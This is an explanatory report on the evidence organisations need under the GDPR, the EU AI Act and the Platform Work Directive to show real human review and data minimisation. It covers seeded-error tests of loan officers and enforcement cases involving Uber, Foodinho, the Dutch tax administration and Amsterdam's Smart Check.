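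| Keep an overview of processing (Article 30 GDPR) | Records of processing activities | Controller and processor, each for its own part | Now |
| Assess high-risk processing (Article 35 GDPR) | DPIA | Controller | Now |
| Meet the requirements for high-risk systems (Articles 8 to 15 AI Act) | Technical documentation | Provider | From 2027 or 2028 |
| Inform deployers (Article 13 AI Act) | Instructions for use | Provider writes them, deployer keeps a copy | From 2027 or 2028 |
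| Work to consistent procedures (Article 17 AI Act) | Quality management documents | Provider | From 2027 or 2028 |
| Assess the system before marketing it (Article 43 AI Act) | EU declaration of conformity | Provider | From 2027 or 2028 |
| Assign capable overseers (Article 26 AI Act) | Staffing, training and test records | Deployer | From 2027 or 2028 |
| Assess effects on fundamental rights (Article 27 AI Act) | FRIA | Certain deployers | From 2027 |

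The technical documentation is the longest of these records. Annex IV requires the provider to describe the system's purpose, main design choices, data, risk management and performance, including its accuracy for specific groups of people. The provider must also assess what human oversight the system needs and include test reports signed and dated by the responsible staff. It must keep the documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market.

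The bank has no general right to see that file. It receives the instructions for use, which must state the tool's accuracy, its known risks and the oversight measures. If the bank wants the test reports behind those statements, it should ask for them in the purchase contract.

The GDPR's records of processing are much shorter. They list the purposes, the categories of people and data, the recipients and, where possible, the planned deletion dates and security measures. Organisations with fewer than 250 employees are partly exempt. As Pliauškaitė reports in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, on 24 November 2026 the European Parliament adopted a wider exemption, which still needs the Council's approval. It would cover companies with up to 1,000 employees, unless the processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk or is a core activity that requires a data protection officer.

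Firms that use AI to decide on loans or jobs will rarely benefit from the new exemption, because such processing usually carries a high risk. An exempt firm would also remain accountable under Article 5(2), so it would still need another way to show what it does with personal data.

### Why most Annex III providers assess themselves

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, a conformity assessment determines whether it meets the requirements for such systems. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, Article 43 requires providers to do this assessment themselves. The provider checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and verifies that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. The provider then signs the EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the system.

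As an exception, the provider of a biometric system may assess its own system only if it applies harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can adopt in their place. Otherwise a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised, must assess the system. Late standards therefore cause the most trouble for biometric providers.

According to Recital 125, the legislator generally preferred self-assessment because existing certifiers have experience in product safety, while these systems pose different kinds of risk. It therefore limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase", though the Commission can later extend it to other Annex III areas. This is understandable, since an engineer who certifies lifts may know little about discrimination in lending. But a provider has a commercial interest in approving its own product, and perhaps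 nobody outside the company will read the file until something goes wrong.

Punzi and colleagues worked with a bank's AI developers and compliance staff on a toolkit that turns Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV of the AI Act into questions for the provider of a recruitment system. The toolkit helps the provider collect and organise evidence, but it cannot supply evidence the provider lacks, such as details of another company's language model. The researchers leave its empirical and quantitative evaluation to future work.

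### How a DPIA differs from a FRIA

Both assessments require an organisation to consider possible harm before it uses a system, but they cover different organisations and ask for different information.

| | DPIA (Article 35 GDPR) | FRIA (Article 27 AI Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Any controller whose processing is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk, with or without AI | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance |
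| When | Before the processing starts; the controller reviews it when the risk changes | Before first use of an Annex III system, except in critical infrastructure; the deployer updates it when the information changes |
| Content | The processing and its purposes, its necessity and proportionality, the risks and the safeguards | How, how long and how often the deployer will use the system, the groups affected, the risks of harm, human oversight, and the response if harm occurs, including complaints |
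| Views of the people affected | The controller seeks them where appropriate | Article 27 does not require this |
| Who receives it | The data protection authority, if a high risk remains or it asks | The market surveillance authority, which the deployer notifies of the results |
| Applies | Since 25 May 2018 | From 2 December 2027 |

The bank needs both a DPIA and a FRIA for its credit-scoring tool. A retail chain that ranks job applicants with AI needs a DPIA but no FRIA, because it is a private company that does not provide a public service. An EDPB legal officer quoted by IAPP said that anyone who needs a FRIA will most likely need a DPIA, but that the reverse is not always true.

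One document can serve as both the GDPR's data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Under Article 27(4) of the AI Act, if a DPIA already meets one of the FRIA's requirements, the FRIA complements the DPIA, so the deployer does not have to repeat the work. The EDPB officer indicated that the coming joint guidelines could confirm that organisations may combine the two.

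The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan data protection website, shows what a combined document can look like. It opens with shared sections on the project, the data, the AI system and the organisations involved, followed by a separate part for each assessment. The DPIA takes up about 40 of the 64 pages and the FRIA five. These page counts do not measure the work involved, because an organisation can fill in the same risk tables for several rights. However, a team that reaches the FRIA on page 60 may be tempted to copy its earlier answers.

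A bank that relied only on its data protection impact assessment (DPIA) would miss much of what the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) is for. In the DPIA, the bank has to justify asking applicants how much rent they pay, whereas in the FRIA it has to describe how loan officers will oversee the tool and what an applicant can do after a wrongful refusal. The bank may justify the rent question very well and still have a complaints office with no power to reopen an application.

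The European Commission's FRIA template will limit how far organisations can design their own. *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published by the Commission on 16 November 2026, states that deployers will have to use the template once it is final. The AI Office drafted it with the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights and plans to offer it as an online tool. The bank can therefore keep one working file and complete the Commission's form from it. Keeping the file's parts separate also lets the bank send its FRIA results to the market surveillance authority without the security details from its DPIA.

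*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an unofficial advice note for EU-funded researchers, has a section on the role of participation. The bank could ask consumer groups and rejected applicants about both assessments in the same meetings, even though only the GDPR has a rule on seeking their views.

### Which guidance has appeared

The European Commission planned a long series of guidance documents for 2026. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them, including separate guidelines on the high-risk requirements, on the duties of providers and deployers, and on substantial modification. Providers and deployers are still waiting for most of these documents.

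| Document | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Joint guidelines on the AI Act and the GDPR | No public draft found |
| FRIA template | Draft, open for comments until 15 January 2027 |
| Guidelines on the high-risk requirements | No public draft found |
| EN 18286, quality management | Final, with a reference in the Official Journal |
| prEN 18228, risk management | Draft of May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3, human oversight | Draft of summer 2026 |

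The Commission and the EDPB had expected to publish the joint guidelines sooner. *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that a draft would follow within months, without waiting for the changes to the two laws. The slides *AI Act and GDPR Interplay* (Pažereckaitė, Geering and Roccia) list DPIAs and FRIAs, accountability, responsibility along the supply chain, bias detection and AI decision-making among the guidelines' topics. Until a draft appears, the bank can combine its assessments on the basis of Article 27(4) alone.

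### What harmonised standards will presume

If a provider applies a harmonised standard whose reference is published in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The provider then does not have to justify each technical choice, but an authority can rebut the presumption with evidence that the system does not comply. Standards are voluntary, and a provider can prove compliance in another way.

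Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that on 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the first reference to a harmonised standard under the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management. The standard covers how a provider organises its work, and a company can follow careful procedures and still sell a credit-scoring tool whose mistakes loan officers do not notice.

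CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". A provider might decide that overseers must catch at least 60% of the tool's serious errors. The standard could help an auditor check whether the provider chose that figure through a proper process and tested against it, but not whether 60% is enough.

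This limit is sensible for a standard that covers every sector, since missing four errors in ten might be tolerable for training courses but not for insulin pumps. But it means that conforming to the standard will not establish whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Following standards under the AI Act also creates no presumption of compliance with the GDPR. A provider that follows all of them may still train on too much personal data, and the bank's decisions may still be solely automated. The bank still has its duties as a deployer, because the presumption covers the system it bought, not the time it gives its loan officers.

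The European Ombudsman called for more transparency in writing these standards after a non-governmental organisation complained in July 2025. In a decision of 25 November 2026, the Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission.

### Why documents and override rates prove little

Documents are good evidence of what an organisation decided and when, but weaker evidence of what happens in practice. For example, a certificate shows that a loan officer attended a course on automation bias, but not that the officer can spot a wrong recommendation.

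The guide to Article 14 from AESIA, the Spanish AI agency, lists 32 documents that can help to show compliance, 20 for the provider, 11 for the deployer and one for both. They are manuals, governance models and descriptions of requirements. The list includes a manual for a function that tests overseers with deliberate errors, but no report on how the overseers performed. A bank could therefore have all 32 documents and still not know whether its officers catch any mistakes.

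The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, does not by itself show whether reviewers catch a tool's mistakes. Many organisations would use it because the software can count it automatically. Suppose two banks each process 2,000 applications, and loan officers at each override 60 recommendations, or 3%. At the first bank, the tool made 60 mistakes and the officers corrected all of them. At the second, the tool made 200 mistakes. The officers corrected 30, missed 170 and changed 30 correct recommendations, so the bank still made 200 wrong decisions.

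Both banks have the same override rate, although the review worked perfectly at one and achieved nothing at the other. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to know which recommendations were wrong.

### A test with 40 hidden errors

In a seeded-error test, the organisation hides known errors among ordinary cases and counts how many the reviewers find. Suppose the bank prepares 2,000 applications and puts errors into 40 of the tool's recommendations, some where the tool has counted a loan that the applicant has already repaid and others where it has read an annual salary as a monthly one. Reviewers must be able to work out the right answer from the file. The bank should not use loans that customers later failed to repay as "errors", since a sound recommendation can still end in default.

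Ten officers review 200 applications each, as part of what looks like normal work. At six minutes per application, the test takes 200 working hours in total. The results might look like this:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Errors caught | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Correct recommendations wrongly overridden | 34 of 1,960 (1.7%) |
| Overall override rate | 60 of 2,000 (3%) |
| Median time per case | 7 minutes for errors caught, 2 minutes for errors missed |
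| Agreement when two officers review the same 200 cases | 96% |

**Errors caught.** With only 40 errors, chance has a large effect on the result. A common way to calculate the range of plausible values is the Wilson interval:

*(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)*

Here *p* is the share caught (0.65), *n* is the number of errors (40) and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. This gives (0.698 ± 0.155) / 1.096, or about 50% to 78%. If the bank had set a minimum of 60%, the test would not show whether its officers meet it.

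If the bank used 160 errors and officers caught the same share, the range would narrow to about 57% to 72%. The bank should then also use 8,000 applications, so that officers still meet one error in every 50 cases. With only 2,000 applications, they would meet one every 12 or 13 cases and would probably become more alert than they are at work.

The formula also assumes that each error is an independent trial. If one careless officer misses several errors, or if many of the errors are nearly identical, the true uncertainty is greater. Each officer saw only about four errors, which is far too few to judge anyone individually. For an officer who caught two of four, the range is 15% to 85%.

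An average can also hide poor results on the type of error that matters most. The officers might have caught 19 of 20 misread salaries but only 7 of 20 repaid loans. The bank should then change the screen so that officers can see whether each loan is still open, and run the test again. It would have little reason to repeat its general training.

**False overrides.** The officers corrected 26 errors but introduced 34 by overriding correct decisions, so wrong decisions rose from 40 to 48. A bank that counted only the corrected errors would have missed this increase. It should also record how serious each mistake is, since the corrected errors may have been more harmful than the new ones.

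Officers spent little time on the files whose errors they missed, which suggests that they were rushing or did not open the documents. If they had spent seven minutes on those files too, poor training or missing information would be the more likely cause.

**Agreement between reviewers.** An agreement rate of 96% sounds impressive, but two officers who accept nearly everything will agree on nearly everything. Suppose each officer overrode six of the 200 shared cases, and only two of those cases were the same. They agreed on 192 cases, although officers who overrode six cases at random would be expected to agree on about 188. Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Here it is:

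*κ = (0.96 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942) ≈ 0.31*

The agreement is weak, which suggests that the officers apply different criteria or notice different things. Even a high kappa would not prove that they are right, because both may overlook the same error.

The bank should choose its measures and pass marks before it sees the results. Article 9(8) of the AI Act will require providers to test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. It does not require this kind of test for deployers' staff, but setting the pass mark in advance keeps a bank from seeing a result of 65% and then deciding that 65% is enough.

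### Where to run the test and whose data to use

AESIA recommends a similar measure, which it calls "forced error". The provider builds a mode that makes the system produce some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it before launch and during training. In AESIA's example of family aid, the system proposes an amount that does not fit the family's income. The official has to notice this, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct amount. The bank could likewise count separately how many errors its officers noticed and how many they corrected.

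AESIA limits the mode to test environments, because an artificial error in the live system could become a real one. But people who know they are being tested tend to be more careful, so they probably perform better in the test than in their everyday work. The EDPS's approach of simulating errors during ordinary work avoids this problem.

A bank can combine the two approaches by adding invented applicants to the officers' normal queue and having the software block any payment, letter or credit record for them. The tool's outputs for real applicants do not change. This would not work as well for a recruitment tool that ranks people against each other, because an invented applicant could push a real one off the shortlist. The employer should test with a completely invented vacancy instead.

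Synthetic cases also limit the use of applicants' personal data. The bank can invent the salary, the payslip and the loans, and it knows the right answer because it wrote the case. If it used 2,000 real files, the officers would look at those people's finances again for a purpose they may not expect, and someone would have to establish which of the old recommendations were correct. If the bank generates its cases from real files, it has to check that nobody can recognise a customer in them. The officers' test results are still personal data.

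The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, contains a clause headed "Testing for automation bias". DIN's published table of contents lists it on the same page as four other headings, so it probably does not set out sample sizes or pass marks in detail. The clause could still matter if it requires providers to test how people use their systems, since a provider can compare several screen designs before any bank buys the tool. A bank would also need its own test, because its officers have different workloads and instructions from the provider's test subjects.

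Test results also become outdated. A new version of the model may make different mistakes, and officers who were good at finding misread salaries may have no experience with these mistakes. The bank should repeat at least a smaller test after a major update and record the model's version number with each result.

### Proving that each piece of data is necessary

Minimisation needs both kinds of evidence too. DPD en xarxa starts its template with the useful question of whether the organisation could obtain the same results with less intrusive methods, such as synthetic data. But the answer is only a "yes" or "no" tick box, which proves nothing by itself. For a credit-scoring tool, the bank can support its answer by removing one piece of information at a time, retraining the model and measuring how much worse its predictions become.

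Suppose the model makes wrong predictions for 10% of borrowers when it uses all the information:

| Information | Error without it | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 12.1% | Keep, because it is essential for judging whether the applicant can repay |
| Rent | 10.6% | Keep, because no other field shows this expense |
| Exact date of birth | 10.0% with age in years instead | Give the model the age only; use the date separately to check identity |
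| Postcode | 10.1% | Remove from the model, because the gain is tiny and it may act as a proxy for ethnic origin |
| Model of phone | 10.0% | Stop collecting it and delete existing data |

The bank has to retrain the model each time it removes a field. If it leaves a field blank in a model that expects it, the predictions may become much worse than those of a model that never used the field, and the test would then exaggerate how much the bank needs the information.

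Overlapping information causes the opposite problem. Suppose the bank also records the total paid into each applicant's account every month. Removing either this figure or the stated income alone might raise the error to only 10.1%, because each largely replaces the other. Removing both would raise it to 12.1%. If the bank looked only at the separate tests, it would conclude that it needs neither. It should drop one, retrain the model and then test the remaining fields again.

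The last column of the table is as important as the numbers, because better predictions alone do not make a field necessary. The postcode improves the model by a tenth of a percentage point. Another bank might defend keeping it, but would have to explain why that improvement justifies the risk and check whether the field makes predictions worse for a particular group.

A decision to delete data does not prove that the data were deleted. The bank's deletion record should name the field, the databases, the date, the number of records, the person responsible and the date when the last backup containing the field expires. It should not list the customers or the deleted values, because that would recreate the data in another file. Someone should then search the application form, the customer database and the training data to confirm that the field is gone, and save the result.

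The EDPB's draft guidelines recommend that developers timestamp the data they collect from websites, mainly to keep it accurate. Timestamps also make deletion easier to prove, because an auditor can search for records older than the developer's own retention limit.

The bank must also deal with the old model, since a trained model can contain personal data. If the version that used phone models stays on a server as a spare, the bank should delete it or record why it still needs the model and when it will delete it.

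## What regulators and courts have accepted as proof

Data protection authorities and courts have already decided whether a company's human review was real and whether an agency needed the data it used. Their rulings rest on the GDPR, or on the national law that preceded it, because the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply until 2 December 2027 at the earliest. Organisations lost most of these cases, so the rulings show more clearly which evidence fails than how much is enough.

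### Uber's review of suspected fraud

Uber uses software to look for signs that drivers are cheating the company or its customers. It permanently deactivated the accounts of several drivers after the software flagged them, and the drivers asked under Article 15 of the GDPR how it had reached those decisions. Uber answered that the decisions were not solely automated because employees in its Risk team had reviewed the cases. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation in 2021.

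On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for three of the four drivers in the Uber deactivation case. It found on the facts that the human reviews were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Uber had given no examples or figures for cases in which a conversation between its Risk team and a driver decided whether a deactivation became permanent, according to the case summary in WageIndicator's *April 2023*. *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, repeats the WP251 standard that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The fourth driver lost because the court found insufficient evidence that Uber had wrongly refused the request.

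Under this reasoning, Uber could have shown real review without speaking to the driver, for instance with files in which employees had examined a fraud signal and dismissed it.

Uber also relied on trade secrets, but it had not argued that a complete refusal was necessary and proportionate to protect them. The court ordered it to disclose the factors behind the decisions and their weight so that drivers could challenge the result, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* by ADCU, the drivers' union that had supported the case. In October 2023 a court in Amsterdam found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 to two drivers, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). These payments were penalties for disobeying the court rather than fines under the GDPR.

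The Court of Appeal issued three rulings that day on Uber and its competitor Ola, and largely granted the drivers' requests for information. It also treated the allocation of rides, prices, driver ratings and fraud-probability scores as automated decisions. But the drivers had asked for information, so the court did not have to decide whether Uber was allowed to automate these decisions. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) predicted major consequences for the right to an explanation, which the Court of Justice has since clarified in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

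In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a collective claim from 2026, a foundation argues that Uber breaches Article 22 of the GDPR when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human intervention, and that no exception applies. These are so far only the foundation's claims.

### Credit refusals without an explanation

In Hamburg, a financial company used software to refuse credit card applications, including some from people with good credit scores. Nobody at the company took part in the refusals, so human review was not in dispute, and the authority examined what the company told applicants who asked for reasons. These applicants had received boilerplate explanations, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*.

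Hamburg's data protection authority announced a fine of €492,000 on 30 September 2025. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000 Fine* (2025) treats the case as a sign of growing scrutiny of algorithmic decisions. The case is weaker evidence on human involvement, because the company was fined for failing to explain its decisions, and the fine does not show how much human review would have taken those decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

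Berlin's data protection authority had earlier fined a bank €300,000 over a similar refusal. According to IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making*, Commissioner Meike Kamp said companies must justify automated decisions "in a valid and comprehensible manner". A general description of credit scoring fails this test because it would be the same for every applicant.

The Austrian authority went further on 25 September 2025 and applied Article 22 itself. The credit agency KSV1870 had calculated a risk indicator and sent it to an energy supplier, which turned a customer away. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* reports that the authority treated calculating and sending the indicator as a prohibited automated decision, much as the Court of Justice had in *SCHUFA*. The authority restricted the processing immediately and ordered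 both companies to disclose information.

### Nationality in Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax administration pays childcare benefits and checks applications for errors and fraud. On 25 November 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the finance minister, who was responsible for the administration, a total of €2.75 million for three ways it had used people's nationality data. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) examines each use separately.

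| Use of nationality | Why the authority found it unnecessary | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the other nationality of Dutch citizens | Dutch nationality was already enough to qualify | €750,000 |
| An indicator for "Dutch" or "not Dutch" in a risk model | A more accurate and less intrusive indicator was possible | €1,000,000 |
| Searches for organised fraud | The search results did not show that nationality helped | €1,000,000 |

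The administration needed some information on nationality, because only Dutch citizens and foreigners living lawfully in the country could receive the benefit. But that purpose did not justify every other use of the information. When the GDPR began to apply in May 2018, the system held a second nationality for 1.4 million people. The authority had advised in 2012 against keeping such data, and the administration did not finish deleting it until June 2020.

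The risk model was a self-learning algorithm with dozens of indicators. Each month it sent the 100 highest-scoring applications to employees for a manual check. From March 2016 to October 2018, not being Dutch could, in combination with other indicators, raise an applicant's score. The administration had added this indicator because of findings from earlier inspections, but the minister conceded that it lacked a proper, objective basis.

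The authority proposed an alternative that reflected the legal conditions: Dutch nationality, EU nationality with registration in a Dutch municipality, or another nationality with a valid residence permit. Although this alternative draws on more facts about each applicant than the original indicator, it is less intrusive because a model could receive only a yes or no on whether the applicant meets the condition, and a lawful resident would no longer score higher merely for being foreign.

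For the fraud searches, the administration argued that a shared nationality could show that a group of suspects was homogeneous, and that experience had linked such groups to organised abuse. The authority checked this against the administration's records. Staff had asked for nationality in all 213 searches they ran between 25 May 2018 and 14 February 2019, but neither the searches nor the reports based on them supported the claim that nationality was relevant. In 2014 the administration had also retrieved data on all 6,074 applicants with Ghanaian nationality after a single fraud signal, and on 363 with Bulgarian nationality.

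Employees checked the applications that the model selected, but this did not help the minister. The model had already used nationality to choose whom to check, so the employees' review could not make that use necessary.

The Dutch data protection authority formally relied on the rules on lawful and fair processing, not on data minimisation. IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* nevertheless connects the duty to delete the data with minimisation. In practice, the authority applied much the same test as for minimisation, asking whether the tax administration could have achieved its aim with less intrusive means. It raised the fines for the risk model and the fraud searches above the normal maximum because both were discriminatory.

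The administration's conduct also counted against it. In July 2017 its director-general told the authority that the administration held no data on the second nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for checks. The administration did not correct those statements until April 2019. An accurate inventory of its data would have exposed the mistake much sooner.

The same administration was fined again in April 2022, this time €3.7 million, for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* reports that the list had no statutory basis, contained many errors and was poorly protected, and that the administration had not involved its internal privacy supervisor early enough.

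### Foodinho's evidence of human review

Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery platform Glovo, has lost two cases that concerned both human review and excess data. In June 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined it €2.6 million and told it to check that its booking and assignment algorithms did not discriminate, according to Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021). GRC World Forums reports that the company had no procedures for riders to obtain human intervention, give their view or contest a decision.

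The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali inspected Foodinho again after a rider died in a traffic accident in Florence in October 2022 and the company's system sent the rider's account a deactivation message. Foodinho said an employee had deactivated the account by hand to stop others from using it, and that the message had gone out by mistake. The inspection grew into a much wider case, and the authority fined Foodinho €5 million in its *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024).

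Foodinho's software gave each rider an "excellence score" based on the previous 28 days of work. In Florence, completed orders counted for 45%, customer ratings for 33%, work during busy periods for 17% and missed shifts for 5%. Riders with higher scores could book shifts earlier. The company argued that riders chose their shifts freely, but its own booking table showed that some shifts in Rome and Milan filled every day. The score therefore affected how much work a rider could get. Other software assigned orders within each shift, and the system also blocked or deactivated accounts.

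Foodinho submitted an expert report to show that people were involved. The authority had access to the underlying data and found several faults in the report.

| What the experts offered as proof | What the authority found |
|---|---|
| 198 manual changes in seven days across Italy | They were changes to scores and shifts, not decisions on how to award the scores |
| Records of deactivations by employees | The database search had selected only records that named an operator |
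| A modest workload of 3,768 deactivations from March to 20 December 2022 | There were 6,369 in the whole of 2022, almost 40% more per day, as well as 53,861 blocked accounts |
| An average speed of document checks that a person could achieve | At peak times the speed was well above what the experts themselves considered humanly possible |

The most instructive mistake was the database search, which covered only deactivations with an employee's address attached. That search would find an employee in every case, even if the software had carried out thousands of other deactivations alone. The experts should have started with all deactivations and counted how many had no operator.

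The workload figures are weaker evidence. Spending ten minutes on each of the 60,230 deactivations and blocks in 2022 would have taken about 10,000 hours, the work of roughly six full-time employees, which is feasible for a company of this size. But the experts had cited the low workload as confirmation of human review, and the higher figures removed that support.

Foodinho also said that staff manually verified the data before a deactivation, but it did not show that their check made any difference. Some grounds for deactivation left staff little to decide, such as a rider's two accounts being active in different cities at the same time, or an account booking several shifts in less than a second. Staff could still have asked whether the data were wrong, but the company produced no evidence that anyone did.

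Foodinho stated that it did not use poor ratings or frequent refusals of orders as grounds for deactivation in Italy, but its own records, in the data file behind the expert report, showed that operators had entered both as reasons.

Foodinho argued that any automated decisions were necessary for its contracts with riders. The authority replied that it objected to the lack of the safeguards required by Article 22(3) of the GDPR, not to the use of the contract exception. For example, riders could complain about customer ratings in general but could not see which order a rating came from, so they had little to base a complaint on. The authority ordered Foodinho to provide human intervention, train the operators and ensure they could ignore the algorithm's output. These requirements closely resemble those in Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, although the authority derived them from the GDPR.

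### Data that Foodinho could not justify

The 2024 decision also describes an unusually clear breach of data minimisation. Glovo's software generated a separate "rating" for riders under a business model that Foodinho did not use in Italy. From 2021 the system gave every Italian rider a fixed rating of 4.5 instead of removing the field. Foodinho did not know about the rating until the inspection, so it could hardly have had a reason for collecting it. It deleted the rating in January 2024.

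Foodinho's app also sent riders' locations to other companies when the riders were not working and, until August 2023, even when the app was closed. Foodinho had installed these companies' software components without fully knowing what data the components transmitted. The authority held that a controller that cannot inspect such data in advance must take effective steps to verify what leaves its systems.

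Foodinho had suspended its facial recognition checks for more than seven months because of software faults and had continued to deliver food. The authority took this as evidence that the checks were not indispensable to the service. By itself, the suspension would be weak evidence against a fraud control, because it does not show whether riders lent their accounts to others more often in the meantime. But Foodinho admitted that the checks could not prevent account sharing on their own. The authority also found that no Italian law permitted the checks, and it banned them.

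The €5 million fine covers all these breaches and several others, including retention periods of up to ten years, so the share for inadequate human review is unknown. The earlier decision was an aggravating factor. Foodinho later said it would not contest the corrective measures and would pay the fine at a reduced rate, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, and the authority gave it 90 more days to make the changes.

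### Amsterdam's test of a welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam examined its own system, Smart Check, before an authority or court had to. The city built the model to select welfare applications for closer investigation, hoping to treat people more fairly than its caseworkers did. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out nationality and gender. In tests on past cases, it still wrongly flagged some groups, including people with a migration background, more often than others. The developers reduced the difference by changing the weight of each past case in training.

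In 2023 the city tried the revised model on new applications. The bias returned, but now the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens and women. The model was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city reported the results and ended the project that November.

No court ruled on Smart Check, so it is not a precedent. It shows that a good result on past data is not enough, because later applicants may differ from the people in the training data. The pilot also gave the city a comparison between the model's results and those of its staff, which Foodinho lacked. An organisation that stops after such a test has lost its investment, but it can show an authority that its assessment could change the decision.

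### What decision-makers looked for

The cases concern different rules, but the regulators and courts asked for similar kinds of evidence. None of them approved a complete set of records, so the last column below is an inference from their reasoning.

| Question | Evidence that failed | Evidence that would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Could the reviewer change the result? | Uber's account of its Risk team | Written authority, and cases in which reviewers rejected the system's proposal |
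| Did people review all the decisions? | Foodinho's search for named operators | A count of all decisions, including those without an operator |
| Did they have enough time? | Foodinho's average figures | The number of cases per reviewer in the busiest hours |
| Was each data field necessary? | The Dutch administration's past experience | A dated reason for the field and a comparison with a less intrusive one |
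| Could the person contest the decision? | Boilerplate replies in Hamburg | The reasons that applied to that person |

Changed outcomes are persuasive because they show that reviewers used their authority. But a company with an accurate system will have few of them, just as it will have a low override rate, so it should also include a sample of cases in which the reviewer agreed with the system and recorded which evidence supported the result.

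Someone who knows what the system does has to give the reasons for each data field. Foodinho's parent company supplied the platform and the Dutch administration had inherited old population records, but the controller remained responsible in both cases. A purchaser should at least compare the supplier's list of fields with the data that its installation stores and sends.

### The Platform Work Directive

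Directive (EU) 2024/2831 combines data limits and human review in one law for delivery riders, taxi drivers and others who work through digital platforms. It was published on 11 November 2024, two days before the second Foodinho decision (Eurofound, *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches*, 2024). Member states had to transpose it into national law by 2 December 2026. Its rules on algorithms protect self-employed people as well as employees.

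| Article | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| 7 | Not use its automated systems to process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, or to collect data while they are neither working nor offering to work |
| 8 | Carry out a DPIA, ask workers and their representatives for their views, and give the representatives the result |
| 10 | Evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, and employ enough overseers with the competence, training and authority to override them |
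| 10(5) | Have a human being take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account |
| 11 | Explain decisions, give written reasons for the most serious ones and answer a request for review within two weeks |

Article 10(5) is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR, because a platform cannot avoid it by relying on a contract or consent. Uber would need a person to decide on every deactivation, and would still have to show that the person really decided, which it failed to do in Amsterdam.

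The directive also protects overseers from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job. The AI Act has no such rule, although the Polish job-centre clerks who feared trouble with their supervisors show why one would be useful.

The limits in Article 7 apply even if the data would help a reviewer. A platform that suspects two riders of sharing an account may not search their private messages to each other for proof. It would have to rely on delivery records and the riders' own explanations. It also may not track riders outside working hours, as Foodinho's app did. The directive prohibits identifying a worker by searching a database of faces, but it does not prohibit comparing a selfie with that worker's own document. Foodinho compared selfies with documents, so the stricter rules in its case came from the GDPR and Italian law.

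Data protection authorities enforce these articles as far as they concern data protection, with fines up to the GDPR's higher ceiling. The EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, lists the transposition measures each state has notified, and a platform should check that list country by country. An entry shows only that a government has reported a law, which may not cover the whole directive.

If a state misses the deadline, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice, and national courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. But a directive does not by itself impose duties on a private company. Until national law imposes them, riders in that state must rely mainly on the GDPR, as the Uber drivers and Foodinho's riders did.
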